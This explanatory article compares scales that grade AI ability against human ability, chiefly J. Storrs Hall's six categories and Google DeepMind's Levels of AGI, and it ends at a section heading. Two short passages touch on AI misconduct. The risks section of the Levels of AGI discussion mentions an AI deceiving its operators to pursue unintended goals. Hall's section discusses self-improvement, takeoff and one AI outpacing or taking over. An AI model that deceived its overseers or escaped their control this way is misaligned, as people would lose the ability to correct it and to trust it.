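# How AI systems are graded against human ability, from below human level to far above it

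## What a scale of AI ability relative to people has to specify

Researchers, companies and governments often describe progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing systems with people, calling them "below human level", "human-level" or "superhuman". Several writers have turned such phrases into graded scales, with numbered levels for individual systems or named stages for phases of progress. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall proposed six categories in 2007, and Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a set of levels in *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023). Other scales measure how much human work a system can take over. These scales use different comparisons, so the same system can get quite different grades on them.

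A translation system might cover forty languages and perform about as well as the median professional in each. Half the professionals in any one language translate better than the system does, so compared with them it is ordinary. But nobody works professionally in forty languages, so the system is superhuman compared with any single translator across all of them. Both are fair comparisons of the same translations.

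The choice of comparison group matters just as much when the task stays fixed. A system at the 90th percentile of a group does at least as well as 90 percent of that group. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 10,000 can translate from Finnish into Portuguese. A system in the middle of those 10,000 is at the 50th percentile of people who have the skill. Only about 5,000 adults in the whole country do better, so the same system is at the 99.95th percentile of all adults.

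*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) describes a thought experiment in which a company announces a new AI and invites the reader to try it. The system fails both tasks the reader sets. Its makers explain that they have built human-level AI, and that it cannot do those tasks because most people cannot do them either. This reply seems absurd only if the reader was comparing the system with a different human. On most tasks the human range, from the weakest individual to the strongest, is wide, and "human-level" can refer to any point inside it.

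The phrase "better than the average human" therefore leaves several things unspecified. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, lists three: which people, which tasks, and what access and effort each side gets. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds that there is no agreed rule for combining abilities, and concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition. That seems right about the phrase on its own, but a sociological comparison can be precise once these gaps are filled, which a scale has to do.

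### Narrow AI, AGI and ASI

The most common division of AI has three parts. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical version. Narrow AI performs one narrow function at human level or better. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can learn and perform almost any intellectual task that a person can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) surpasses people in virtually all domains, though writers differ on how far and in what respect.

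Dividing AI into narrow AI, AGI and ASI leaves no class for systems between the first two. O'Neill and colleagues report that most experts still class ChatGPT as narrow, alongside the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, while some think that current models have moved beyond that class. ChatGPT writes essays, solves equations and debugs programs, which is more than a single narrow function, but it is classed as narrow because it falls short of AGI. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said in October 2026 that AI systems were "already in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics and could still fall short in common sense, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. A system with that profile meets part of the description of ASI but fails part of the description of AGI.

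AGI also has no fixed definition. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized the term in the early 2000s for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and Morris and colleagues observe that this wording leaves both the tasks and the people unspecified. This ambiguity leaves room for disagreement about whether a given system is AGI. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press conference for the language model GPT-6 Astra by welcoming his audience to the era of AGI. The same day, ARC Prize, the foundation behind a reasoning test on which Astra had just set the record, wrote that it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) traces such disagreements to at least three uses of the word: a system that does well-defined work under human supervision, one that can do the job unsupervised, and one that surpasses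 everybody, which is superintelligence. By this account, people who say that AI has already reached human level almost always mean supervised work, while those who deny that AGI has arrived have one of the more demanding uses in mind.

Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the six families of definition considered, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on a psychological profile, on position in a scheme of capabilities or on the efficiency of learning did not. The economic definitions could not settle the claim without data on replaced labor, and one skeptical position rejects yes-or-no answers. A single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the tally is only an illustration. Still, the number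 of tasks a system finishes and the speed at which it learns are different things, so more test results will not make definitions based on them agree.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, take this as a reason to replace AGI as a goal with several specific ones. Morris and colleagues instead keep the term and divide progress towards AGI into steps, modelled on the standard levels of driving automation, which gave regulators and carmakers a common vocabulary for partly automated cars. They want each step to have its own tests and its own list of new risks, so that policymakers can attach rules to a step before anyone has settled whether AGI has arrived.

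Forecasters also need clearly defined levels of ability. In the expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The dates are 69 years apart, though the two descriptions sound nearly the same. O'Neill and colleagues note that on the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first "general AI system" was 2062 as of 2020 and 2032 as of April 2026. When a forecast covers only a distant endpoint, nobody can check it against earlier events. Intermediate steps make such checks possible, provided that people can tell when a system has reached one.

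A label alone does not specify a degree of ability. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on September 29, 2026, an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that the order applies to the official language of federal agencies and that the new term has, for now, the same legal meaning as the old one. That meaning covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set, which would seem to include an email spam filter. The order also calls for a draft of a new statutory definition by late November 2026. If the drafters want the term to indicate a degree of ability, they will have to make the same choices as anyone else who builds a scale.

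### Five design choices

A scale of AI ability relative to people has to specify five things: which tasks count, which people to compare the AI with, what unit to report the result in, how to combine many results into one, and where each level ends and the next begins.

A scale of AI ability has to specify which tasks count. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work", a phrase that Morris and colleagues point out may leave out abilities without a clear market price, such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence. Their own scheme covers cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, and makes physical tasks optional. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed a set of five tests that includes cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which no system without a robot body could pass. A scale also has to define generality, the range of tasks on which a system reaches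 a given level. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight senses of the word in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can already do, the capacity to train it for any task, and success on material absent from its training. Some scales recognize only narrow and general systems. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this division and prefer five grades of generality. Finally, a scale has to specify the conditions of each task, since allowing a calculator changes what an arithmetic exam tests.

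In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to grading AI by whether it beats people at tasks. She asks whether everything a human being does is a task. If beating people at a task is enough, she argues, then superhuman machines have existed since the Second World War, when the British computer Colossus broke a code faster than people could, and nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning us. She is right that being better than people at particular tasks does not imply being more than human. A performance ranking doesn't need that inference, but it must name the tasks each time it calls a system "superhuman", because the word alone can be read as "more than human".

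Choosing the people to compare AI with involves a reference population and a human baseline, which are easy to confuse. The reference population is the group that a claim is about, such as all adults, or adults who have the skill. The human baseline is the measured performance of a sample of people on the same test under the same conditions. Establishing a baseline takes more work than naming a population because it requires recruiting and testing people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance, so many claims about a population rest on little or no data.

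A scale also has to specify its unit. A percentile expresses rank, so a system that already beats everyone cannot rise any further. An Elo rating, used in chess, is calculated from game results, and the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score between the two players. It can keep rising past the best human as long as there are opponents to play. A time horizon is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Hall's upper categories use a headcount, in which one AI equals some number of people working together. No general formula converts any of these units into another, so two scales with different units may disagree without either being wrong.

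A scale also needs an aggregation rule, which turns many scores into one level. Suppose that a system reaches the 99th, 99th, 95th, 40th and 10th percentiles on five tasks, and that a scale has boundaries at the 50th and 90th. The mean is 68.6, which clears only the lower boundary. A "most tasks" rule puts the system above the upper boundary, since three of the five scores exceed 90. A minimum rule, which uses the lowest score, puts it below both. Real proposals also differ in their rules. Morris and colleagues require a given performance on most tasks. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) requires a system to pass a threshold in every family of tasks, and counts its worst result within each family. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) replaces levels with a single score from 0 to 100 percent. O'Neill and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27 percent on this measure and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Under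 any rule, a single grade hides how performance varies across tasks. Morris and colleagues want developers to publish that variation, partly for safety, because a system that becomes strong at chemical engineering before it becomes strong at ethical reasoning may be dangerous.

A scale also has to specify the boundaries between its levels. The Levels of AGI framework sets them at percentiles of skilled adults, and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) restates the framework's top level as outperforming 100 percent of humans. Any boundary drawn through a continuous ability is partly arbitrary. With boundaries at the 50th and 90th percentiles, a system at the 89th percentile shares a level with one at the 51st but not with one at the 90th.

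### Order and distance

Whether it makes sense to do arithmetic with numbered levels depends on the kind of scale. On an ordinal scale, the numbers show only which level is higher, so levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 could be renamed 1, 2, 10 and 50 without losing any information. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts of whatever is being measured. Celsius is an interval scale, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. An interval scale can be relabeled without losing information only by moving the zero point or changing the size of the unit, so that *x* becomes *ax* + *b* with *a* greater than zero.

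Invented figures for two skills, each with the same four levels, show what goes wrong when people treat order as distance.

| Level | Cut among people with the skill | Typing speed (words per minute) | Capital cities named, out of 195 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th percentile | 60 | 120 |
| 2 | 90th percentile | 80 | 180 |
| 3 | 99th percentile | 100 | 195 |
| 4 | Above the best person | More than 200 | Impossible |

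The size of a two-level gain depends on the unit of measurement, which the levels don't specify. A typing system that climbs from level 1 to level 3 gains 40 words per minute, while one that climbs from level 2 to level 4 gains more than 120, at least three times as much. Measured by the time needed to type a 600-word page, though, the gains are almost equal, because the first climb saves 4 minutes (from 10 to 6) and the second saves a little over 4.5 (from 7.5 to just under 3). The capitals quiz has no level 4, because the best people already have a perfect score.

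This affects two common uses of levels, averaging and trend lines. A system at level 4 on half its tasks and level 2 on the other half is "level 3 on average" only if the steps are equal in size. The minimum rule and the "most tasks" rule have the advantage of needing only the order of the levels. The mean of five percentiles given earlier is open to the same doubt, since equal steps in rank may not be equal steps in ability. When someone plots levels against years and extends the trend line, its slope depends on how the levels happen to be numbered, and Morris and colleagues themselves warn that the rate of progress between levels may be nonlinear. Distances between Elo ratings do have a meaning, to the extent that the Elo model fits the games. A gap of 200 points predicts an expected score of about 76 percent for the stronger player, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters.

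### Chess engines and language models

Chess engines are about the easiest AI systems to place on such a scale, and language models are among the hardest. A chess engine is a program that only plays chess. It explores many possible sequences of moves, scores the positions they lead to, and picks the move that holds up best against strong replies. With a single task, there are no scores from different tasks to combine, and game results provide the unit of measurement.

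A language model is a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable numerical settings. Developers train it on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. People use it through a product such as ChatGPT, inside a harness, which is the software that manages the model's memory, tools and repeated attempts. The harness can change the model's score on a test. A model's abilities are also uneven. GPT-5, for example, is strong in mathematics, reading and writing but poor at storing long-term memories. A model's grade therefore depends on all five choices.

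## Hall's six categories, from hypohuman to hyperhuman

Hall sorted artificial intelligence into six categories in *Kinds of Minds*, chapter 15 of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, and named each with a Greek prefix. Four are levels of ability, from below human to far above it: hypohuman, diahuman, epihuman and hyperhuman. The other two, parahuman and allohuman, are kinds of AI that can be at any level. Hall wanted the names to show how any expected degree of AI ability relates to the others and to human intelligence. He avoided "transhuman" and "posthuman" because they usually refer to modified people, and "superhuman" because it also describes comic-book heroes.

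### The four levels

A hypohuman AI is not quite as smart as a person. The Greek prefix *hypo* means "under", which can also mean under somebody's moral or legal rule, and Hall uses both senses. The robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction are mostly hypohuman because they are a little less clever than people and have to obey them. Hall also put most AI of 2007 in this category, even though IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion ten years earlier. An AI could be much cleverer than its owners and still obey them, so the two senses don't have to go together. Only the comparison of ability works as a level, because the higher levels have nothing that corresponds to obedience.

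*Dia* means through or across, and diahuman AI is AI whose abilities are crossing the human range. Hall thought "human-equivalent" was a misleading name because chess programs had already passed the human range, while programs that read and wrote had not yet reached it. Since abilities develop so unevenly, there is no single moment when machines match people. "Diahuman" therefore describes a phase in the development of AI, and an individual AI only by extension. Hall admitted that the phase has no sharp boundaries and that it is hard to say which abilities matter in the comparison. He gave no rule for choosing those abilities or for combining them into an overall grade.

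Early in the diahuman phase, an AI can do simple jobs competently, but only if people train it for them. Hall's marker for the core of the phase is the development of what he called autogenous learning, which the system directs for itself. Towards the end, AIs are as autonomous as the brightest people, and decide what they need to learn as well as learning it.

The history of the field explains why Hall gave learning so much weight. In *Self-improving AI*, an article he adapted from another chapter of the book, Hall (2007) argued that AI research was close to producing a mind with everything except the ability to learn and grow. Programs that learned from experience could not learn outside an area fixed in advance, and general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them. The programs closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, appeared to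 work well at first but then stopped making progress.

Hall judged in 2007 that AI was just entering the early diahuman phase. He reasoned that some people, like the AIs of the time, don't learn well and can do only simple jobs for which they need training. This puts the start of the phase at the bottom of the human range and judges it by one kind of ability. But people who learn slowly at work can usually hold a conversation and recognize nearly everything in a room. The programs of 2007 could do neither, so on those tasks AI was still below the human range.

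*Epi* means upon or after. An epihuman AI is just above the range of individual people but still continuous with it. Hall suggests imagining the ten smartest people you know, without their egos and each copied a hundred times, which gives a thousand very bright people willing to work on the same project. The reader can also imagine one very bright person who has a thousand times as long for every task. Hall also discusses "weakly godlike AI", a phrase from the science fiction writer Charles Stross. He takes "weakly" to mean that the AI would still have to obey the laws of physics, and he admires the contrast between the two words. The phrase would not work as the name of a level, though, because a hyperhuman AI would have to obey them too.

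A hyperhuman AI is equal to a thousand tightly integrated epihuman AIs. Hall expected it to be substantially better than the human scientific community at any given task, and to understand all of science as one body of knowledge. *Hyper* and the Latin *super* both mean "over", but English tends to use *hyper* for the greater excess. For example, supersonic means faster than Mach 1, and hypersonic means faster than Mach 5.

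### Parahuman and allohuman AI

Parahuman AI, in Hall's scheme, is designed around a theory of how people work, so that it can work with them. *Para* means alongside, as in "paralegal". Hall says the word does not specify a level of ability, though he describes parahuman AI directly after diahuman AI, which can make it look like a stage between human and epihuman. He saw forerunners in the sociable robots of Cynthia Breazeal, a roboticist at MIT. He expected later parahuman AIs to act as doctors, lawyers and secretaries, and as teachers that model how each student is absorbing the material. The same understanding of people would also help an advertising AI win trust it did not deserve. By this definition people are strongly parahuman themselves, since many of their inborn skills are for dealing with other people.

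An allohuman AI (*allo* means "other") differs from people in its senses, its built-in ways of representing the world, or its motives. It might have to learn physics without the instincts people have about how objects behave. Hall doubted that built-in abilities make as much difference as one might think. Practiced readers read much faster than they can talk, even though reading is learned and talking comes naturally. He expected motives and styles of communication to account for most of the difference between allohuman AIs and people. His examples are Mr. Spock from *Star Trek* and an intelligent ant.

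A robot pet and a hyperhuman tutor could therefore both be parahuman. The two kinds can also overlap. An AI with quite alien motives could still be designed to work well with people, and Hall writes only that the terms can be "largely" contrasted. He expected the distinction to matter less as AIs advanced, because a capable enough AI could learn whatever a job required.

### Working through the numbers

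An epihuman AI is worth ten people copied a hundred times, or a thousand people, and a hyperhuman AI is worth a thousand epihuman AIs, or about a million very bright people. Hall also writes that a single hyperhuman AI would be as productive as the whole human race, which numbered more than six billion in 2007, several thousand times as many. His article on self-improvement puts scientists and engineers at roughly 1 percent of the population. In the United States of 2007, with about 300 million people, that makes three million, or three times the headcount of a hyperhuman AI. To outdo them, the AI would have to make up the difference through how bright its million are and how tightly they are integrated, and Hall puts no number on either.

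Hall expected human-level AI to become epihuman by getting faster. He assumed an AI that learns but does not radically improve itself. He predicted that ten years after human-level AI arrived, the same software on machines of the same cost would do the same tasks a thousand times as fast as a person. He based this on Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval. A thousandfold gain in ten years requires doubling every year (2¹⁰ is 1,024), but most statements of the law give a longer interval. Doubling every 18 months yields about a hundredfold gain in ten years, and doubling every two years yields a 32-fold gain. At those rates, a thousandfold gain takes 15 and 20 years, respectively.

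Hall's figure is too high at the usual rates even if Moore's law never fails. He placed the burden of proof on anyone who doubted the law, because people had predicted its end so often since the 1970s, but that does not justify the figure. Better software could close the gap. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, chapter 20 of the book, Hall notes that better algorithms have tended to speed programs up about as much as better hardware. If each doubles speed every two years, the combined gain over ten years is 32 × 32, which is again 1,024. But the prediction requires the software to stay the same.

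Hall illustrated the thousandfold speed-up with four feats. Multiplying each of his times by 1,000 gives the time a person would need for the same task, if the factor is right.

| Feat | Hall's time for the AI | Multiplied by 1,000 | Rough time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an average book | 1 second | 17 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes (80,000 words at 250 a minute) |
| Take a college course, with homework and research | 10 minutes | 167 hours | 135 hours (9 hours a week for 15 weeks) |
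| Write a book, with research | 2 to 3 hours | 2,000 to 3,000 hours | 1 to 1.5 years of full-time work |
| Produce a lifetime's intellectual output, including the learning | 2 weeks | 38 years without sleep | 58 years, awake for 16 hours a day |

Hall's figures for taking the course, writing a book and living a lifetime fit a speedup of 1,000 reasonably well, but the figure for reading a book is too fast by a factor of roughly twenty. A person sped up a thousand times would need about 19 seconds to read the book, and Hall gives one second.

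Measuring an AI as a number of people also requires an estimate of one human brain's computing power, and the estimates Hall used differed widely. He put the total processing power of the Internet at 10,000 human brains by the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate, but only 10 by the inventor Ray Kurzweil's. A computer equal to one brain by Kurzweil's estimate equals a thousand by Moravec's, so by its hardware alone it could be diahuman or epihuman.

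### Two criteria for epihuman AI

"Just above the range of individual people" and "a thousand very bright people" are different criteria, and an AI can meet one without the other. An AI that is slightly better than the best living scientist in every field but works at a human pace is above the individual range, yet it does only one person's work. Now suppose that an AI is exactly equal to a thousand copies of the ten smartest people some reader knows. Probably none of the ten is the best mathematician in the world, so the AI would get through a huge amount of mathematics but might still miss a proof that that mathematician could find. If it did, it would meet Hall's headcount but still be inside the human range on the hardest proofs.

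Hall distinguished an AI's speed from its intelligence. He asked whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially. He observed that people like Newton and Einstein are generally thought to have seen things that ordinary people could not have seen however long they took.

A thousand people are also not equivalent to one person with a thousand times as long, though Hall uses both to describe the same AI. A thousand people cannot read a novel a thousand times faster than one of them could, because a reader has to know the earlier chapters to follow the later ones. Hall's four feats all describe the fast individual. But Hall worried that a single mind, even with unlimited time, might become so set in its ways that it got stuck on a poor theory. A scientific community has an advantage here because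 it can try many assumptions and eventually find some that fit, even though individuals often start from the wrong ones.

He went on to argue that science as a whole can learn without limit, even if the average individual cannot. This may explain why he measured the upper levels in numbers of people. If a community of human minds can already learn anything, a better AI is a larger and faster version of that community. Hall concluded that machines would differ from people in quantity, not quality. He held that people could understand any particular thing a hyperhuman AI did, but would find it ever harder to keep up with everything it did. His argument doesn't fully support his conclusion, because it rests on science having met no limit so far. The argument also fits poorly with his remark about Newton and Einstein, which implies that they differed from other people in more than speed. If one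 intellect can surpass another in quality, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks, then measuring AI in numbers of people leaves out an important difference.

### Economic effects and self-improvement

Hall expected diahuman AIs to be valuable, to attract money and attention to the field, and to cause a stir in philosophy and perhaps religion. He did not expect them to change the human condition much, unless the diahuman phase lasted long enough for Moore's law to make human-equivalent robots very cheap compared with human labor. He assumed that AI would probably have moved past the phase by then.

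That assumption is hard to reconcile with his own forecast. Progress that makes an AI a thousand times as fast at the same cost also makes an AI at the original speed about a thousand times cheaper. If faster hardware turns human-level AI into epihuman AI, then very cheap human-level AI, which Hall treated as an exception, would normally arrive at the same time, at least for work that needs no robot body.

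Hall thought an epihuman AI could stand in for a fairly large company or a field of academic research. As more of them appeared, they would add significantly to the world's wealth and knowledge, though no single one could disrupt the economy. Hyperhuman AIs would make human effort an ever smaller share of the total. Hall claimed that a mature nanotechnology could replace all the factories, buildings, roads and vehicles of the United States in a week, as an example of how much room he saw for improvement.

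Hall also used headcount to estimate how fast an AI could improve itself. A diahuman AI that does computer science adds one scientist to a field already working on better AI, so he expected it to make little difference. He estimated that in 2007 the field had about a thousand top people working on its core questions. An epihuman AI could therefore improve itself about as fast as the whole field was then improving AI. It would have to weigh this against the money it could earn from other work, as a business does when deciding how much to reinvest. A hyperhuman AI would soon improve itself significantly faster than people could.

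These rates depend on the number of human researchers in the field as well as on the AI. An AI that does the work of 1,000 researchers doubles the effort of a field of 1,000 but adds only a tenth to that of a field of 10,000. As a field grows, an AI must do the work of more researchers to produce the acceleration that Hall associated with the epihuman level.

Hall thought a full decade would most likely pass between the first general AIs with autogenous learning and AIs significantly more capable than people. He gave several reasons. He estimated that only the top ten or so supercomputers of the day could run a diahuman AI, and even those would only approximate a normal person. Nobody had the software, and its early versions would be full of bugs. People need about ten years to become experts in a field, and he expected developers to need years of experience with early AIs. He thought money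 would probably speed up progress before self-improvement did, because a widely recognized breakthrough would draw funding and talent into the field.

He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, since automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI. That order now looks wrong, because language models were writing programs before there was any agreement that they had reached human level. The order also matters for his timetable, because his case against a sudden takeoff, in which an AI rapidly rewrites itself into something far more capable, relied partly on AIs learning to program late.

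### Reception and later use

Few people seem to have used Hall's six terms. Hall went on writing and speaking about AI, but his *Curriculum Vitae* lists papers and talks up to 2013, and none of their titles contains any of the terms. One paper, written with Ben Goertzel and others, has "Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence" in its title, although Hall had earlier called the similar term "human-equivalent" misleading.

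"Hyperhuman" does appear in a survey of self-improving software by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). The survey mentions Hall's 2008 argument that AI needs hyperhuman ability before it can start to improve itself recursively. That would be a "Catch 22", because self-improvement is supposed to be how AI becomes hyperhuman. Since the argument is Hall's, this is hardly independent use of the term. In Hall's 2007 book, AI does not have to make all of the improvements itself, because human researchers and faster hardware advance it through the diahuman phase.

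The book got some attention, including a short academic review, Shostak's *Beyond AI* (2009). The investor Peter (2007), in *Beyond AI*, a review on his Bayesian Investor Blog, praised the chapters on consciousness and ethics. He did not mention the six categories, but his main criticism is relevant to them. Hall recognized that AIs might differ in ability much more than people do, and that this could remove the evolutionary pressure to cooperate, but he dismissed as ludicrous the idea of one AI taking over the world by its own efforts. Peter agreed that some imagined takeoffs were too fast to be likely, but he argued that if general-purpose AIs improved at different rates for long enough, most of Hall's discussion of ethics would become irrelevant. He compared those left behind to the Neanderthals, who had little chance to adapt as modern humans accumulated knowledge.

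The same objection applies to the claim that no single epihuman AI could upset the economy. Hall pictured many AIs passing through the epihuman phase at about the same time, each small compared with the rest of the economy. If one AI became hyperhuman while its rivals were still diahuman, by his count it would be worth about a million of them.

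## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI: percentiles of skilled adults

Hall's term "diahuman" mainly describes a phase in AI development, while the Levels of AGI grade individual systems on generality and performance. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Morris and colleagues, including Shane Legg, presented the scheme at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 and revised it in September 2025.

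### How a system gets its level

To grade a system on a task, an evaluator ranks it among adults who have the skill the task requires. For writing in English, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. A system reaches Level 2 on the task at the 50th percentile, Level 3 at the 90th, Level 4 at the 99th, and Level 5 if it outperforms everyone. Level 1 has no percentile, and a system reaches it by equaling or slightly surpassing an unskilled human. The evaluator repeats this over a wide range of cognitive tasks, and the system's overall level is the highest one it reaches on most of them. For a narrow system, the evaluator only needs to grade the task or small set of tasks it is designed for.

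Morris and colleagues give example systems for most combinations of level and generality.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
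| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Jigsaw's toxicity detectors; Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant; PaLI, which answers questions about images; IBM's Watson; the best language models on some tasks | None yet |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | The grammar checker Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
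| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero (chess, shogi and Go), Stockfish (chess) | None yet; such a system would be ASI |

Morris and colleagues renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but kept its threshold at the 99th percentile. Both names are still in use.

Language models appear twice in the table because their abilities are uneven. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, which made them Emerging AGI overall. The 2025 revision keeps this assessment, so it doesn't show how newer models would rate.

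The levels also help clarify older disagreements about AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could discuss many topics and perform many tasks. Morris and colleagues place that idea of AGI at the Emerging level. They match Legg's own definition, and most others, to Competent AGI, and OpenAI's definition to Exceptional AGI. Two people could therefore agree that a model is Emerging AGI but disagree about whether to call it simply AGI.

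### The six principles

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. The first is to judge a system by its capabilities, not the processes behind them. This rules out the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", which requires a machine to have a mind, and Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, which requires AI to rival the brain in complexity. A system could reach any level without being conscious or thinking as people do.

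The second principle requires both generality and performance, which excludes a chess engine, however strong, and a model that attempts every task but is often wrong. The third limits the required tasks to cognitive ones, including metacognitive tasks such as knowing when to ask a person for help.

Under the fourth principle, a system counts as AGI once it has shown it can do the tasks, even if nobody has put it to work. Morris and colleagues want to keep legal and social obstacles out of the definition. For example, a law against AI doctors would not lower the level of a system that could do a doctor's cognitive work. The fifth principle, ecological validity, is that tests should resemble tasks people value in real life, rather than being chosen mainly because they are easy to score automatically.

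The fourth and fifth principles can lead to different grades. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert, but they say it may be only Competent in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that produce its best images. They also want tests to approximate performance in actual use. A test with ordinary users would then give the lower grade and a test with skilled prompt writers the higher one, so an evaluator has to decide which to report.

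The sixth principle is to define a series of levels, each with its own risks. Morris and colleagues expect job losses at the Expert level. They associate Exceptional AGI and ASI with the most extreme risks, such as an AI deceiving its operators to pursue a goal the operators did not intend. They think most of the danger below Expert AGI comes from what people do with the systems. A higher level can also reduce a risk, since an Expert system makes fewer mistakes than an Emerging one.

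### Why autonomy has its own scale

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, also from 0 to 5. At Level 0, people do everything without AI. At Level 1, AI is a tool for minor parts of a task, such as checking grammar. At Level 2, it is a consultant that does substantial work when a person calls on it, such as summarizing documents. At Level 3, it is a collaborator on equal terms with people. At Level 4, confusingly named "Expert", it leads the work while a person gives guidance or does parts of the task. At Level 5, it is an agent that acts on its own.

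"Levels of AGI" rates ability and autonomy on separate scales because greater ability makes more autonomy possible but doesn't require it. A school may want pupils to write without AI however well AI writes, and someone learning to drive needs a car that doesn't drive itself. The risks also depend on both scales. Using AI as a tool can erode people's skills, while a fully autonomous AI could be misaligned and pursue goals its users don't want.

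Given this separation, the levels of driving automation are closest to the autonomy scale, because they describe who does the driving. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarizes the standard levels. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 3 the car can handle all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At Level 5 no driver is needed under any conditions. No level is defined by driving better than a given percentage of motorists, so the analogy is a good argument for having steps but doesn't support dividing performance at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles.

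The two scales are also less closely linked than the table of autonomy levels suggests. The table pairs a fully autonomous agent with Exceptional AGI or ASI, but Morris and colleagues also write that a fully self-driving car would probably be a narrow AI at Level 4 or 5. Such a car would be fully autonomous at driving without being general.

### How many tasks count as "most"

Nobody can yet carry out the whole grading procedure, because Morris and colleagues supply no benchmark, or standard set of tests. They don't specify which tasks it should include, whether any are compulsory, or what share a system must pass. They say the choice is very complex and should involve many organizations and disciplines. Google DeepMind returned to the choice of tests in its 2026 cognitive framework.

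"Levels of AGI" does not define what share of tasks counts as "most", and the choice can greatly change a system's grade. Suppose a system beats an unskilled human on all ten tasks in a test, reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on eight, the 90th on six and the 99th on three. If "most" means more than half, the system is Expert AGI. If it means two thirds, the system is Competent AGI, and if it means 90 percent, the system is Emerging AGI.

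Morris and colleagues expect the right share of tasks to be very high but below 100 percent. They point out that people don't perform consistently across all tasks either, and we still call them generally intelligent. This is a good reason to reject a minimum rule, but it doesn't help in choosing between 70 and 95 percent. They also write that passing a majority of the benchmark would be enough for practical purposes, which sounds like a much lower threshold than "very high".

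*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* puts numbers on the share of tasks. It adds a "broad" column between narrow and general, for systems that surpass 90 percent of experts in at least one field and match an unskilled human elsewhere. The next stage requires competence in about 20 percent of everyday tasks, and the one after that, Expert performance on about 90 percent of all tasks. The 20 percent figure comes from the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb that a fifth of skills would cover four fifths of situations, not from any measurement of tasks. The 90 percent stage would easily satisfy the "most tasks" rule, but in this scheme it is still one step below Expert AGI.

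Morris and colleagues want a living benchmark, to which testers can keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do. New tasks make it harder for developers to prepare a system for a fixed test. They can also lower a system's level even if the system hasn't changed. If testers add five tasks on which the system in the example falls below the 50th percentile, it reaches the 90th percentile on 6 of 15 tasks and the 50th on 8 of 15. Under the more-than-half rule, it drops from Expert to Competent. A reported level should therefore come with a date and the benchmark version.

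It is easier to show that a system has not reached a level than that it has. Morris and colleagues write that testers need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. Under a strict reading, a few failures would disqualify a system that passes most of the benchmark. But Morris and colleagues seem to mean common failures, since they regard very specialized ones as irrelevant in practice.

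Another open question is whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI. Morris and colleagues think this may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety technology, because that driver is the realistic alternative. As that technology improves, the same car could rank lower.

### Who counts as skilled

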